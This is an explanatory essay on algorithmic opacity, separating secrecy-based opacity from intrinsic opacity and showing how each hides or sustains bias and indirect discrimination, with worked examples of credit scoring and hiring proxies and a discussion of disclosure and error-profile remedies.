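# Algorithmic black boxes: chosen and intrinsic opacity, and how they lead to bias and discrimination

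## Black boxes, two kinds of opacity, and discrimination

An algorithmic black box is a computer system whose inputs and outputs a person can observe, but whose workings they cannot see or cannot understand. For example, someone applying for a loan online may enter an income and an address and be refused without an explanation. Banks, employers, courts and welfare offices use such systems to make decisions or to advise the officials who make them. Critics fear that some of these systems treat women, ethnic minorities or other groups worse than everyone else, and that opacity contributes to this.

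The term "black box" covers both systems whose workings are hidden and systems whose workings are hard to understand even when anyone can inspect them. *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016) gives two definitions. The law professor Frank Pasquale defines a black box as a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose way of turning one into the other is a mystery. The Oxford dictionary's definition includes both kinds of opacity, describing internal workings that are "hidden or not readily understood". Access is enough to resolve the first kind but not the second. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) points out that writers also use the phrase for two purposes at once, to report that we do not know how a system works and to complain that its opacity blocks public scrutiny.

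### How a model learns from past cases

An algorithm is a procedure for turning an input into an output. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) suggests thinking of it roughly as a computer program. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers built "expert systems" from knowledge supplied by human specialists. This took a lot of time and money, and the rules often fitted real situations badly. With machine learning, developers supply examples instead, and the computer finds patterns in them. Many workplace scheduling and scoring tools still run on hand-written rules, as Arora and Calegari (2026) note in *Inside the Black Box*, so a black box need not contain any artificial intelligence.

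A made-up bank shows the parts of a learned system. The bank wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay, and it has records of ten thousand old loans. These are its training data. Each record holds some facts about the borrower, called features: say, the number of payments missed in the past year (x₁) and the number of years at the current address (x₂). Each record also carries a label, which is the answer the computer should learn to predict: "defaulted" or "repaid". A standard method called logistic regression combines the features into one number and turns that number into a probability p of default:

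z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The three numbers b, w₁ and w₂ are the parameters. Training means finding good values for them. The computer starts from arbitrary values, calculates p for every old loan, compares the results with what happened, and shifts the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this until further shifts no longer reduce the error. The formula with its final parameters is the model.

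Suppose training sets b = −2, w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = −0.1. An applicant with two missed payments and three years at the same address has z = −0.5, which gives a predicted default risk of about 38%. Without the missed payments, the risk would be about 9%. If the bank refuses everyone above 20%, it refuses this applicant because of the missed payments, and anyone who knows the three parameters can check that with a calculator.

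People make decisions all along this path, which Arora and Calegari divide into defining the problem, preparing the data, training the model, and testing and deploying it. Someone at the bank chose the label, the features and the 20% cutoff. The label is fairly obvious for a loan but not for hiring. Zuiderveen Borgesius asks whether a "good" employee is the one who sells the most or the one who is never late, and the choice can favour some groups over others before training starts.

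A deep neural network has the same ingredients in far greater number. It consists of many layers (hence "deep") of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple function, such as replacing any negative total with zero, and passes the outcome to the next layer. Training again consists of small shifts that reduce the error, but a large network has billions of parameters to shift. The 0.9 in the bank's formula is plainly the weight on missed payments, but a single parameter deep inside a network usually has no such clear meaning, because its effect depends on thousands of others. The units in the middle layers also calculate quantities that nobody chose or named.

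### Opacity by choice and opacity by nature

Subjective opacity comes from a human choice, whether secrecy, a contract, a design decision or a failure to keep records, and a different choice would remove it. Objective opacity belongs to the system itself and remains even when an expert has full access to the code, data and parameters.

Both labels are uncommon in English, and the first is easily misunderstood. "Subjective" here means that a subject, a person or organisation, chose the opacity. It does not mean "a matter of opinion", since whether a company has published its formula is a fact. "Objective" means that the difficulty lies in the object, not that the system is neutral. English-language authors make much the same distinction in other terms. Liu, Lin and Chen (2019), in *Beyond State v Loomis*, an article about an American court case, distinguish a "legal black box" from a "technical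 black box". Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, distinguish "deliberate opacity" from technical opacity.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders and shops use, is a plain case of opacity by choice. A woman's car loan at first fell through because SCHUFA passed on wrong information about her, according to a press release from the state data protection authority, Datenschutz Baden-Württemberg (2014). She went to court over how much the agency had to tell her about her score, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed her claim on 28 January 2014. According to the law firm Hunton's summary of the ruling, credit agencies had to disclose personal data. But the score formula, the weights and the make-up of the comparison groups counted as trade secrets, according to conference slides by Blasek (2025). The slides give logistic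 regression as an example of the scoring method, which is the method the imaginary bank uses, but with more features. If that was SCHUFA's method, a statistician with the weights could have recalculated any score.

SCHUFA has since shown that much of this opacity was its own choice. In 2026 it introduced a new score, from 100 to 999 points, based on twelve criteria. It now tells people that they can calculate the score themselves from their own data, without statistical training. According to PwC Legal, a person with no defaults, collection proceedings or similar problems on file automatically gets 264 of the points. The comparison with the old score is imperfect because SCHUFA simplified the score as well as publishing it. PwC Legal puts the old method at about 250 data points, so most consumers might not have understood the old formula even if SCHUFA had published it. SCHUFA also still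 keeps some of its scoring secret. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, cites an investigation by two German news organisations which found that SCHUFA still runs other models beside the public one, including a separate score for mortgages.

An employer might rank CVs with a neural network whose developer has published every parameter, as the makers of "open-weight" language models do. A rejected applicant's expert could download the network, run the same CV through it and trace each of the billions of calculations, yet still be unable to say why this applicant ranked below another. A court order for disclosure would not help, because nothing has been withheld. According to *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), even a system's own creators, with the source code, the trained parameters and all the datasets, find it difficult or impossible to understand how these combine to form a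 decision.

Objective opacity makes such a network's outputs hard to explain, but it interferes much less with measuring them. Cofone grants in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* that engineers often cannot say exactly why a specific input produced a specific output. They can still describe what data went in, how often the system errs and how they tested it. The expert in the CV case could feed the network a thousand CVs from women and a thousand comparable ones from men, then count how many from each group it favours.

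Real systems often combine chosen and intrinsic opacity. If a company keeps a neural network secret, forcing it to publish the parameters removes the secrecy but not the complexity, so the right remedy depends heavily on the source of the opacity. The boundary between the two kinds is also blurry, since somebody chose to use a complicated network where a short formula might have worked, and a formula that a statistician finds easy may be impenetrable to the person it scores. The source of the opacity may hardly matter to that person when they are refused. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) points out that technical complexity and deliberate concealment both leave people with too little information to understand a decision, and so to contest it.

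### Bias and discrimination

Algorithmic bias is a statistical pattern in which an algorithm systematically produces worse errors or outcomes for some groups. Anyone with the right data can measure it, but measurement alone cannot establish whether discrimination, which is a legal or moral wrong, has occurred.

Pricing at Princeton Review, an American tutoring company, shows the difference between bias and discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that the company charged between 6,600 and 8,400 dollars for its online service depending on where the customer lived. Investigators found that customers in areas with many Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely to see a higher price, regardless of income. This is bias in the statistical sense, but Zuiderveen Borgesius thinks the company probably did not set out to treat anyone differently by origin, and had perhaps tried out prices and found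 that people in some neighbourhoods would pay more. Whether it broke the law depends on more than the prices, including which statute covers the sale and what justification the company can offer. Conversely, a bank that turns away one applicant because of her religion has discriminated against her, even if its overall figures barely change.

Non-discrimination law protects people only on certain grounds, called protected attributes, such as race, sex, age or disability. A system that sorts people in a new way, uncorrelated with any of these attributes, may be unfair, but most non-discrimination statutes do not cover it.

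Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. The imaginary bank would clearly be doing this if it added a feature for ethnic origin and let it raise the predicted risk. The nearest term in American law is "disparate treatment", though American courts generally look for an intent to discriminate, which European law does not require.

Indirect discrimination does not require such a feature. Under the European Union's Racial Equality Directive, it occurs where an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of some racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. In the United States, the term is "disparate impact". The European Court of Human Rights has held that indirect discrimination does not necessarily require discriminatory intent.

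The bank's formula could violate this rule. Take two applicants with one missed payment each. The first has lived at the same address for ten years and the second has just moved in. The formula gives the first a risk of about 11% and the second about 25%, so with a cutoff of 20% only the first gets the loan. Recent immigrants tend not to have lived at their current address for long, so length of residence is a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. The bank could answer that avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim and that length of residence predicts default. A court would then have to weigh how much the feature adds to the prediction and whether a less harmful alternative would work nearly as well. Zuiderveen Borgesius calls this standard open-ended and often difficult to apply. That seems right, since two reasonable judges could disagree about the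 same three parameters.

### Where opacity comes in

Before any of that weighing starts, a person who complains of indirect discrimination must show, often with statistics, that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group more than others. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a customer whose bank automatically refuses a loan on its website. The customer does not know why, and cannot tell whether the bank refuses a disproportionate share of women. The bank's formula would explain the refusal, but checking for a disproportionate effect requires figures on who gets loans and who does not, which the bank could release without publishing any code.

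Cofone and Strandburg write that opaque systems can "mask errors, entrench bias, and obscure discrimination". These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support another. To show that opacity causes discrimination, a researcher would want a transparent system that does the same job on the same data and treats the groups more equally. But transparency may not make treatment more equal. All three parameters of the bank's formula are visible, and the newcomer still gets no loan. If opacity only hides discrimination, the disparity exists either way, and opening the system or sorting its decisions by group should reveal it. Opacity might also cause harm later, by preventing people who suspect or know of a disparity from proving a case or finding the part of the system to repair.

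Opacity also affects which evidence anyone can collect. An outsider who can only submit inputs and compare outputs may establish a pattern without learning the reason for it. An investigator can look for the reason in the internal records, but usually needs the owner's consent or a legal order to see them, and owners who consent may not be typical. Judgments about an algorithm also depend on what it is compared with. *Conceptualising Contestability* concedes that human officials are often opaque too, and Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that an algorithm can look bad beside an ideal decision-maker but no worse than the people it replaced. Does opacity, then, cause discrimination, hide it or prevent its correction, and what kind of evidence can distinguish these?

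## Conceptual analysis: where opacity comes from and whether it is always a choice

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between the way machine learning works and the way people reason. When a bank says that it cannot explain a refusal, it may mean that it does not want to, that the customer would not understand the explanation, or that nobody has one. The mismatch arises because training adjusts many numbers at once to reduce error, and nothing in that procedure steers them towards reasons a person would recognise.

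Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, divides opacity in nearly the same way and considers how the law could respond to each form. Proprietary opacity protects an investment. For example, the maker of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, treats its formula as a trade secret. A court can order the maker to disclose it. Complex opacity affects systems that take specialist skill to understand, and courts already call expert witnesses to explain such systems. Neither remedy works for natural opacity, which Chesterman finds in some deep learning systems. The programmers of AlphaGo, which beat a human champion at the board game Go in 2016, could not explain how it had arrived at its strategies. The law may need new forms of explanation for decisions made this way, or may have to accept that they have no explanation, or keep machines out of them.

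Liu and colleagues distinguish just two kinds of black box, legal and technical. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) covers only intrinsic opacity and divides it by degree into weak and strong black boxes.

| | Chosen (subjective) | Depends on the reader | Intrinsic (objective) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burrell | secrecy | technical illiteracy | mismatch with human reasoning |
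| Liu and colleagues | legal black box | – | technical black box |
| Chesterman | proprietary | complex | natural |
| Bathaee | – | – | weak and strong black boxes |

Opacity caused by technical illiteracy does not fit neatly into a division between chosen and intrinsic opacity. If a bank prints its loan formula in a brochure, the formula is not secret and a statistician can follow it, but many customers cannot. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel considers only opacity that affects skilled creators and users, but someone who has been refused a loan cannot ignore illiteracy so easily. Organisations can often choose to reduce this kind of opacity, as SCHUFA did when it introduced a score that people can calculate themselves. But it is a gap between a system and a particular reader, and a competent adviser can close it without changing the system.

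The opacity of old software is harder to classify. Chesterman thinks that experts can in principle explain what he calls complex systems, which have often grown over time as different people added to them. Creel discusses climate models with a similar history, whose programmers have joined many smaller models and patched them with "kludges", local fixes that make the program run but have no theoretical justification. The philosophers Lenhard and Winsberg concluded that no method could give some of these models the kind of transparency they had in mind. A benefits system that several contractors have patched over twenty years could be in the same state. People chose to make each patch and not to document it, but publishing the code now would not reveal the reasons for the patches.

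Bathaee distinguishes strong from weak black boxes by what an investigator can recover. With a strong black box, nobody can determine how the system reached a decision, which information settled it, or which inputs mattered more than others, even by analysing the outputs afterwards. The inner workings of a weak black box are also opaque, but probing it gives a rough ranking of the inputs by importance. That could be enough to show that a lender's system gives more weight to length of residence than to missed payments.

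It is hard to think of a real system that is a strong black box to its own owner. Anyone who can submit two applications that differ only in length of residence can see whether the answer changes, although a few such tests may mislead if the inputs interact. Bathaee concedes in a footnote that both categories are idealisations. An owner can, however, make a system nearly a strong black box for everyone else by forbidding tests, in which case the opacity is chosen.

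### What makes a neural network opaque

Bathaee gives two causes of intrinsic opacity. One is complexity. A neural network spreads each decision over thousands of units, and no unit holds a distinct part of it. The other is dimensionality, the number of inputs a system uses together. Bathaee illustrates this with the support vector machine, a method that separates two groups of cases by finding the boundary with the widest gap on either side. If the inputs are height and weight, the boundary is a line that can be drawn on paper, but nobody can picture the boundary for seventeen inputs.

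But people can understand some boundaries that they cannot picture. The imaginary bank with the three-parameter formula also draws a line. It refuses everyone for whom 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ is more than about 0.61, where x₁ is the number of missed payments and x₂ the years at the current address. A customer with one missed payment therefore needs just under three years at the address to avoid refusal. If the bank adds fifteen more features, nobody can picture the boundary, but a statistician can still read the seventeen weights. Support vector machines can also draw curved boundaries, which may have no such list of weights to read.

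Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, looks for the causes more systematically, starting by distinguishing two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it produces a given output from a given input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, the training data led to its parameters. A rejected loan applicant might want to know what in her file counted against her (inference) or which past loans led the bank's model to count it (training).

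Writers have blamed the opacity of deep networks on five of their properties:

- Size: they have an enormous number of parameters.
- Continuity: they calculate with continuous quantities, not separate symbols.
- Nonlinearity: a change in an input does not always have a proportional effect.
- Instrumentality: the units in the middle layers have no meaning that anyone defined in advance.
- Incrementality: they train on small batches of examples, one after another.

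The test for whether a property causes opacity is to add it to a small model that everyone agrees is transparent and see whether the model becomes opaque. Removing the property from a network would be a poor test, because another property might be enough to keep the network opaque. Søgaard compares this to a book that is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences, so shortening the sentences alone would not make it easy. The two starting models are a decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then questions, and naive Bayes, which estimates from the training data how often each feature goes with each label and combines the resulting probabilities.

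None of continuity, nonlinearity and instrumentality produces opacity in this test. Naive Bayes uses continuous probabilities, yet a small version is easy to follow. Nonlinear rules are familiar from simple tax systems, where a rate applies only above a threshold, and the most common nonlinear function in neural networks has the same shape. Søgaard compares instrumental units, which have no defined meaning, to compound quantities such as mass, which is volume times density.

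Networks are a little harder to interpret than the comparison with mass suggests, since physicists have a name and a theory for mass. A unit in a lender's network might combine postcode and first name into something close to ethnic origin, with no label to show it. An expert would probably notice this if the unit had only those two inputs but might miss it if there were thousands, which supports Søgaard's view that the problem comes from size.

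Size is enough to make a model inference-opaque, whether or not it is a neural network. If naive Bayes classifies a short film review as positive, a person can explain that four favourable words outweighed two unfavourable ones. In a long review, there are too many words to hold in short-term memory. A decision tree with a million nested questions is also too large to follow. Calling a type of model "interpretable" therefore means little without considering its size, though Søgaard doesn't say how many parameters make a model too large to understand.

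Søgaard argues against the idea that the combination of all five properties causes opacity. Some deep networks lack one or another of the properties, and the literature seems to contain no example of a small model that is inference-opaque. Søgaard does not present this lack of examples as proof that size is the only sufficient cause.

Training opacity has a different source. Incremental training is enough to cause it, unless the method guarantees the same result whatever the order of the examples, as one tree-building algorithm does. In a neural network, even one with only two parameters, each final value results from a long series of small shifts and may depend on that order. In a naive Bayes model of any size, each parameter reflects a statistic that anyone with the data can recalculate.

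Training opacity is partly a record-keeping problem, and so partly a matter of choice. Søgaard describes networks whose developers never stored the order of the training examples, or later deleted it. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that developers can make any computer system reproducible, even one that uses randomness. But a complete training log would not be an explanation. According to Søgaard, someone would have to summarise at least m × n² interactions for a network with n parameters trained on m batches. With a million of each, that is a billion billion interactions. Better records would therefore remove only the chosen part of training opacity.

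### The algorithm, the code and the run

People who demand that a company "open the algorithm" may want different things. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the program's code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data used.

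If the imaginary bank publishes its formula, everyone can know the rules. But the code might treat a missing address history as zero years, so that anyone with an incomplete record counts as newly arrived. That could hurt immigrants in particular, and someone would have to understand the code to find the problem, because it would not appear in the published formula. If the system mixed up two customers' files during one run, the formula and the code could both be correct, and only a record of that run would reveal the mistake.

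A neural network can be opaque even when its code is short and clear and a computer can print out every calculation in a run, because nobody may be able to state the rules that the network applies. Creel points out that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the training and the one that results from it. A company that had published only the training algorithm could truthfully say that it had published "the algorithm", although an applicant who suspects discrimination mostly needs to know about the one that training produced.

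Søgaard argues that networks are less opaque than people because their calculations can be printed out. For example, a doctor whose patients with sleep apnoea all happened to have bushy eyebrows may now diagnose the condition partly by eyebrows without being aware of it, and nobody can print out the doctor's reasoning. The same bias would be easier to catch in a network, since an investigator could run the network on the same patient's record with only the eyebrows altered. This is a good argument against holding machines to a standard that no official meets, but it does not make the printed calculations any easier to read.

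### Is opacity always a choice?

Kroll denies that any system is wholly inscrutable and calls the idea of a purely opaque computer system a "category error". People build software for a purpose and decide that it is fit for that purpose before they use it. They can therefore record their reasons, including what the requirements were, who set them, and which alternatives they rejected and why. They can also measure what the system does. Aircraft makers give strong guarantees of safety even though aircraft systems are extremely complex. On this view, when people affected by a system cannot understand it, the cause is the power of those who control it.

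Kroll gives the example of a credit model that picks up a correlation between good clothes and creditworthiness. Nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, so a careful lender should reject the model during validation, and can see why without tracing its calculations. But the example is easy because someone already knows that the model uses clothing. If a neural network worked from photographs, the lender would first have to discover what it was responding to, and could test for clothing only if someone thought to do so.

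Kroll grants that the mechanisms of learned models are generally difficult to understand, but calls the resulting barrier a choice, "perhaps one born of laziness". He and Søgaard therefore disagree less than they seem to, because they mean different things by "understanding". A network can have excellent records of its purpose, data and tests and still be inference-opaque.

For a complaint of indirect discrimination, the bank's records may matter more than the mechanism. They could show that the bank never compared refusal rates for women and men, or that it compared them and ignored the result. Kroll objects to an individual right to explanation partly because it does not address such questions about groups. The mechanism becomes more important when someone wants to repair the system, because refusal rates can reveal a disparity without showing which combination of inputs produces it.

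The records also have to exist, and people have to be able to see them. Kroll says that information about a system's design almost always exists, but that badly documented development is remarkably common. Even good records can be kept secret. Foryciarz, Leufer and Szymielewicz (2020) describe iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that claimed to detect lies at borders. When a member of the European Parliament asked for its ethics assessment, the authorities refused because they considered it commercial information, so this opacity came from a decision to withhold a document and not from the system's technical complexity.

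Some choices produce opacity even when nobody means to hide anything. Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar (2024), in *Deconstructing Design Decisions*, trace black boxes to abstraction, a basic programming technique in which programmers divide a system into components and define each by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. Nobody then needs to think about the inside of every component, and large systems could hardly be built otherwise. The technique also sets where one party's responsibility ends, and people later forget that someone chose that boundary. For example, a firm that sells a scoring component may regard biased loan records as the bank's problem, while the bank assumes that the firm has dealt with them.

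Foryciarz and colleagues extend the argument to the choice of model. An organisation may pick a neural network because it believes opaque models are more accurate, wants publicity for using the latest methods, wants to save work in preparing data, or would rather avoid scrutiny. Only side-by-side comparisons can show whether opaque models are more accurate. The other three are poor reasons for using a system whose decisions nobody can explain to the people it refuses.

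Still, choosing to deploy a network does not make it understandable. A court could find that the bank should never have bought the network and still be unable to tell the applicant why the bank refused her. Kroll calls the use of inadequate technology "malpractice", which seems a fair name for the bank's decision to use the network. Calling all opacity chosen helps to assign blame for such decisions, but it can also create the false hope that an order to disclose will produce an explanation.

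### A working test

Two questions help to separate blame for opacity from its remedy: would disclosure to an expert remove the opacity, and was a more readable system available that could have done the job?

A secret points formula is subjectively opaque, because disclosing it to an expert would remove the opacity. The second question hardly arises, since the system is already readable.

A published neural network, like the one that ranked CVs, leaves nothing more to disclose, so its opacity is objective. The remedy then depends on the second question. If a short scoring table would have predicted repayment about as well, the bank is responsible for having chosen the network and should replace it. If no readable model predicts nearly as well, the bank has to rely on testing the network's results or stop automating the decision.

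A secret neural network is opaque both by choice and intrinsically. Disclosure would remove only the secrecy, but it would let an expert examine the training data and run tests. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from comparing the network with a readable model, because they cannot test it. They may not even know that it is a neural network. Cofone observes that organisations' claims of complexity are sometimes true and sometimes a way of avoiding accountability. Outsiders can hardly tell which while the system remains secret. Disclosure should therefore come first, even when it will not explain the decisions.

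Neither question always has a clear answer. An expert might understand a system after a year of study but not after an afternoon, and the answer may change as researchers learn to interpret more of what happens inside neural networks. A readable system may have been available only at a much higher cost. The patched benefits system is also hard to classify, because disclosure might no longer help, although better documentation would have kept it readable.

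Conceptual analysis can show that a bank that calls its system too complex to explain can still account for its data and tests, but it can't show how often such claims of complexity are honest. Foryciarz and colleagues state that many of the well-known systems found to be biased used simple, readable methods, which would mean that opacity in those cases was more often chosen than intrinsic. They give no count, though, and investigators may find bias more easily in simple systems.

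Chesterman warns that opaque decision-making may provide cover for discrimination, but finding out how often it does requires evidence from real systems, which no classification of opacity can provide.

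## Theory: how bias enters a model and what opacity adds

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), which Zuiderveen Borgesius calls a seminal paper, the American legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst describe five ways a learned model can disadvantage a protected group without anyone intending it. None of these requires the model to be secret or hard to understand. Barocas and Selbst also describe masking, a form of deliberate discrimination for which secrecy is very useful.

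### Five routes and a disguise

Bias can enter a model through the choice of what to predict. Defining a good employee as one who is never late, for example, will disadvantage people with an immigrant background if they are poorer on average and live further from the office, even if they do better work than their colleagues. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a police force that trains a model to predict arrests. The model will favour applicants who would make many arrests over those who would get on well with residents. A hospital programme has a similar flaw if it predicts what patients will cost when doctors want to know how ill they are.

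The labels on the training data may also record prejudice. In the 1980s a British medical school built a program to sort applications, based on its admission files from earlier years. The program marked down women and people with an immigrant background because the people who made the earlier decisions had done so. A medical journal remarked that it was "merely reflecting that already in the system". Kleinberg and colleagues think that predicting a human judgment, such as a past hiring decision or a manager's rating, may be the most important source of accidental disparate impact.

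A model can learn bias even from accurate labels if the sample is skewed. If the police stop immigrants more often, police records will contain more offences by immigrants. If the police then use a model trained on those records to decide where to patrol, they will send more officers to the streets where they made those stops and record still more offences there. Boston used a phone app, Street Bump, that reported potholes as people drove over them. Poorer people were less likely to own smartphones, so their roads might have gone unrepaired. The city tried to correct this bias.

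The developers' choice of features can have the same effect. An employer that looks for graduates of famous universities will miss people from groups that rarely attend them. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that collecting too little information can be as harmful as collecting the wrong kind. A model given someone's high school but not their grades cannot identify a pupil who did well at a poor school.

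The last of the five is the proxy, like length of residence in the bank's formula. An investigator needs the trained model or its results only to find proxies. They can find the other four from a statement of what the model predicts, a list of its inputs and a description of its training data, all of which an organisation could publish even if nobody understood its model.

Masking means using these routes on purpose. The American retailer Target reportedly used purchases of about 25 products to predict which customers were pregnant and send them advertising. An employer with similar predictions could turn pregnant women away without ever recording a pregnancy. Chander (2017), in *The Racist Algorithm?*, doubts that many companies would program discrimination deliberately, since several people usually work on the same code and a hacker or a disgusted employee might expose it. This argument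 is more convincing for hand-written rules than for learned models, because one person can skew a training set without leaving a trace in the code.

### One rule in two forms

A hypothetical employer wants staff who will stay at least two years. It has 500 applicants from ethnic group A and 500 from ethnic group B. Postcode X is a long bus ride from the office, and past employees from X tended to leave early. Of the applicants, 100 from group A and 400 from group B live in X. The employer's hiring model has no field for ethnic origin. It rejects everyone in X and passes everyone else.

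| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Live in postcode X (rejected) | 100 | 400 |
| Pass | 400 (80%) | 100 (20%) |

Group B's pass rate divided by group A's is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US agencies that enforce employment discrimination law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of disparate impact. Such a ratio is a reason to investigate, and the employer can still try to justify the practice.

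The ratio would still be 0.25 if the employer published this rule. If the rule is merely secret, disclosing one line ("reject if postcode is X") would let anyone who knows the city see its discriminatory effect.

Now suppose the employer deletes the postcode from its data. According to a government report that Chander cites, one company left applicants' place of residence out of its hiring algorithm out of concern about racial discrimination. But the model may have other inputs that carry the same information. Say it has 400 trivial facts about each applicant, such as their phone network or the hour at which they applied, each true of 55% of people in X and 45% of people elsewhere. One such fact is almost useless for guessing where someone lives. But on average, about 220 of the 400 will be true of a person in X, and about 180 of a person elsewhere. If the facts are independent of each other,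 the standard deviation is about 10 (the square root of 400 × 0.55 × 0.45), so a cutoff at 200 lies two standard deviations from either average and sorts about 98% of people correctly. A model that rejects everyone above 200 passes about 79% of group A and 21% of group B, a ratio of 0.27.

Barocas and Selbst call this problem "redundant encodings". Real facts overlap, so a real model would need more of them, or stronger ones, to infer someone's group, but these are not hard to find. Chander cites a study that used only Facebook "likes" to classify users as African American or white and was correct in 95% of cases.

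Disclosing this second model reveals 400 small weights, none of them on a postcode. An expert who already suspected bias by postcode could compare scores in X with those in the rest of the city, but would need the applicants' records as well as the weights. In a deep network, the facts might also act in combination, so there would be no separate weight for each fact. Counting who got through is equally easy for both models, though, and gives nearly the same result.

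### What each kind of opacity adds

Secrecy hides the bias from the people it harms, because a rejected applicant from X who does not know the rule cannot tell that her neighbours were probably rejected too. Intrinsic opacity can also hide the bias from the employer, who may have deleted the postcode in good faith and believe that this solved the problem.

A hidden error is also less likely to be corrected. Cofone and Strandburg note that keeping an inaccurate system secret prevents people from complaining about its quality. Applicants who know about an error can sometimes correct it themselves. For example, someone who learns that a system marks down signs of gender can remove them from her CV. But when a model uses the 400 facts, changing one hardly moves the score. The error may also sustain itself, because a model can learn only from cases whose outcome somebody observed, and the employer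 never finds out how long the people it rejected would have stayed.

The decision is also harder to contest. Someone who knows about the postcode rule can reply that she owns a car, or that the bus service has improved since those employees left. If she instead receives a list of 400 facts, each with a tiny weight, she has nothing in particular to dispute.

Secrecy obstructs proof from the start, because the employer holds the figures that would show the ratio of 0.25. Intrinsic opacity causes more trouble later, once the disparity is known and the two sides are arguing over whether the employer could have used a less harmful model. Even then, the applicant's expert may not need to understand the model, because retraining it without some of the inputs and comparing the results could be enough. But the expert would need access to do this, and the outcome of the case can depend on what each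 party has to prove.

### Secrecy as a conflict of interest

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose effort it cannot observe, as a car owner relies on a mechanic. Cofone and Strandburg think that secret algorithms create this problem on a large scale. In their account, the public is the principal, and the agents are the organisations that design, buy and use the systems. A welfare office easily fits this description. They include private employers and lenders because laws against discrimination give these firms duties to the public, and outsiders cannot see when the firms neglect them.

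An agent can let the public down when it designs or buys a system. It may spend too little on accuracy because the mistakes harm other people, or it may avoid only the mistakes that would bring it blame. An official who releases a defendant who then commits another crime can expect criticism, while an unnecessary detention is much less visible. Police departments that buy crime-prediction software will complain if it misses a crime, but the people the software wrongly flags have no say. When somebody later asks how the system works, the agent has reasons to refuse, because disclosure may bring it lawsuits and embarrassment while most of the benefit goes to others. Cofone and Strandburg think ordinary incentives are enough to explain this behavior, without assuming malice.

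If they are right, secrecy both hides bias and contributes to it. An employer that expects nobody to discover the ratio of 0.25 has less reason to pay for a better model.

Organisations usually defend secrecy by arguing that applicants would game the system or that competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both can happen. But gaming is a serious risk only if the system relies on an imperfect measure that people can easily change without becoming any more deserving. A charity that hires people for their commitment to community service, for example, could safely publish a requirement of five years' volunteering at ten hours a week, since hardly anyone would fake that. People could easily game a requirement of a single ten-hour stint, but that would be a poor test of commitment even if it were kept secret. Some other factors, such as an applicant's age or the employer's choice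 of training data, can't be gamed at all.

They are also sceptical about trade secrets. Secrecy benefits society only where a developer could not otherwise earn back its investment, and a government that orders a custom system has already paid for the work. Competitors can uncover most industrial secrets by buying the product and taking it apart, but they cannot do this with a lender's scoring system, whose decisions are scattered among thousands of customers. Technical opacity can further help a company hide even things it could easily publish, such as what it trained its network to predict.

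Cofone and Strandburg would distinguish honest claims from pretexts by looking at a system's error profile, meaning how often it wrongly refuses people and how often it wrongly approves them, overall and in each group. They argue that publishing these rates would not help applicants game the system or competitors copy it.

The designers have probably done their job if both rates are low in every group, but probably not if both are high, in which case there is little innovation to protect. In between, it matters which errors are more common and which groups they affect. Refusing food aid to a family that needs it is worse than giving it to one that could manage without, so a benefits office whose mistakes are mostly wrongful refusals should have to explain why. Differences between groups are an especially strong warning, and an average can hide them. In one of their examples, a system is wrong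 in 10% of cases overall, but in 3% of cases for one group and 35% for the other, which is possible if the first group makes up about 78% of the people.

These warning signs would determine how much an organisation has to disclose. It would first publish its error profile, its outcomes by group and some information on how representative its data are. An organisation that could not produce an error profile would fail this minimum standard. A marked disparity would create a rebuttable presumption that something is wrong, and an organisation that could not justify the disparity would have to reveal more, perhaps its data sources or parts of its code. The most sensitive details might go only to an auditor, regulator or court bound to confidentiality, although these intermediaries can also have conflicts of interest, for instance if the audited company pays the auditor.

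The employer in our example would have to publish its pass rates of 80% and 20% and then defend them. The procedure would work just as well for the model with 400 facts, because the results trigger it and nobody has to understand the weights first. This is an advantage over demands to "open" the algorithm.

Cofone and Strandburg write that if two groups have the same error profile, it is reasonable to conclude that the system is unbiased. However, this requires measuring errors against the right decisions, and they grant that organisations will often have to use their training or test data instead. Measured that way, the medical school's program could have looked excellent, because it reproduced the old decisions. Cofone and Strandburg also want outcomes by group published, which would at least have shown that women were doing badly.

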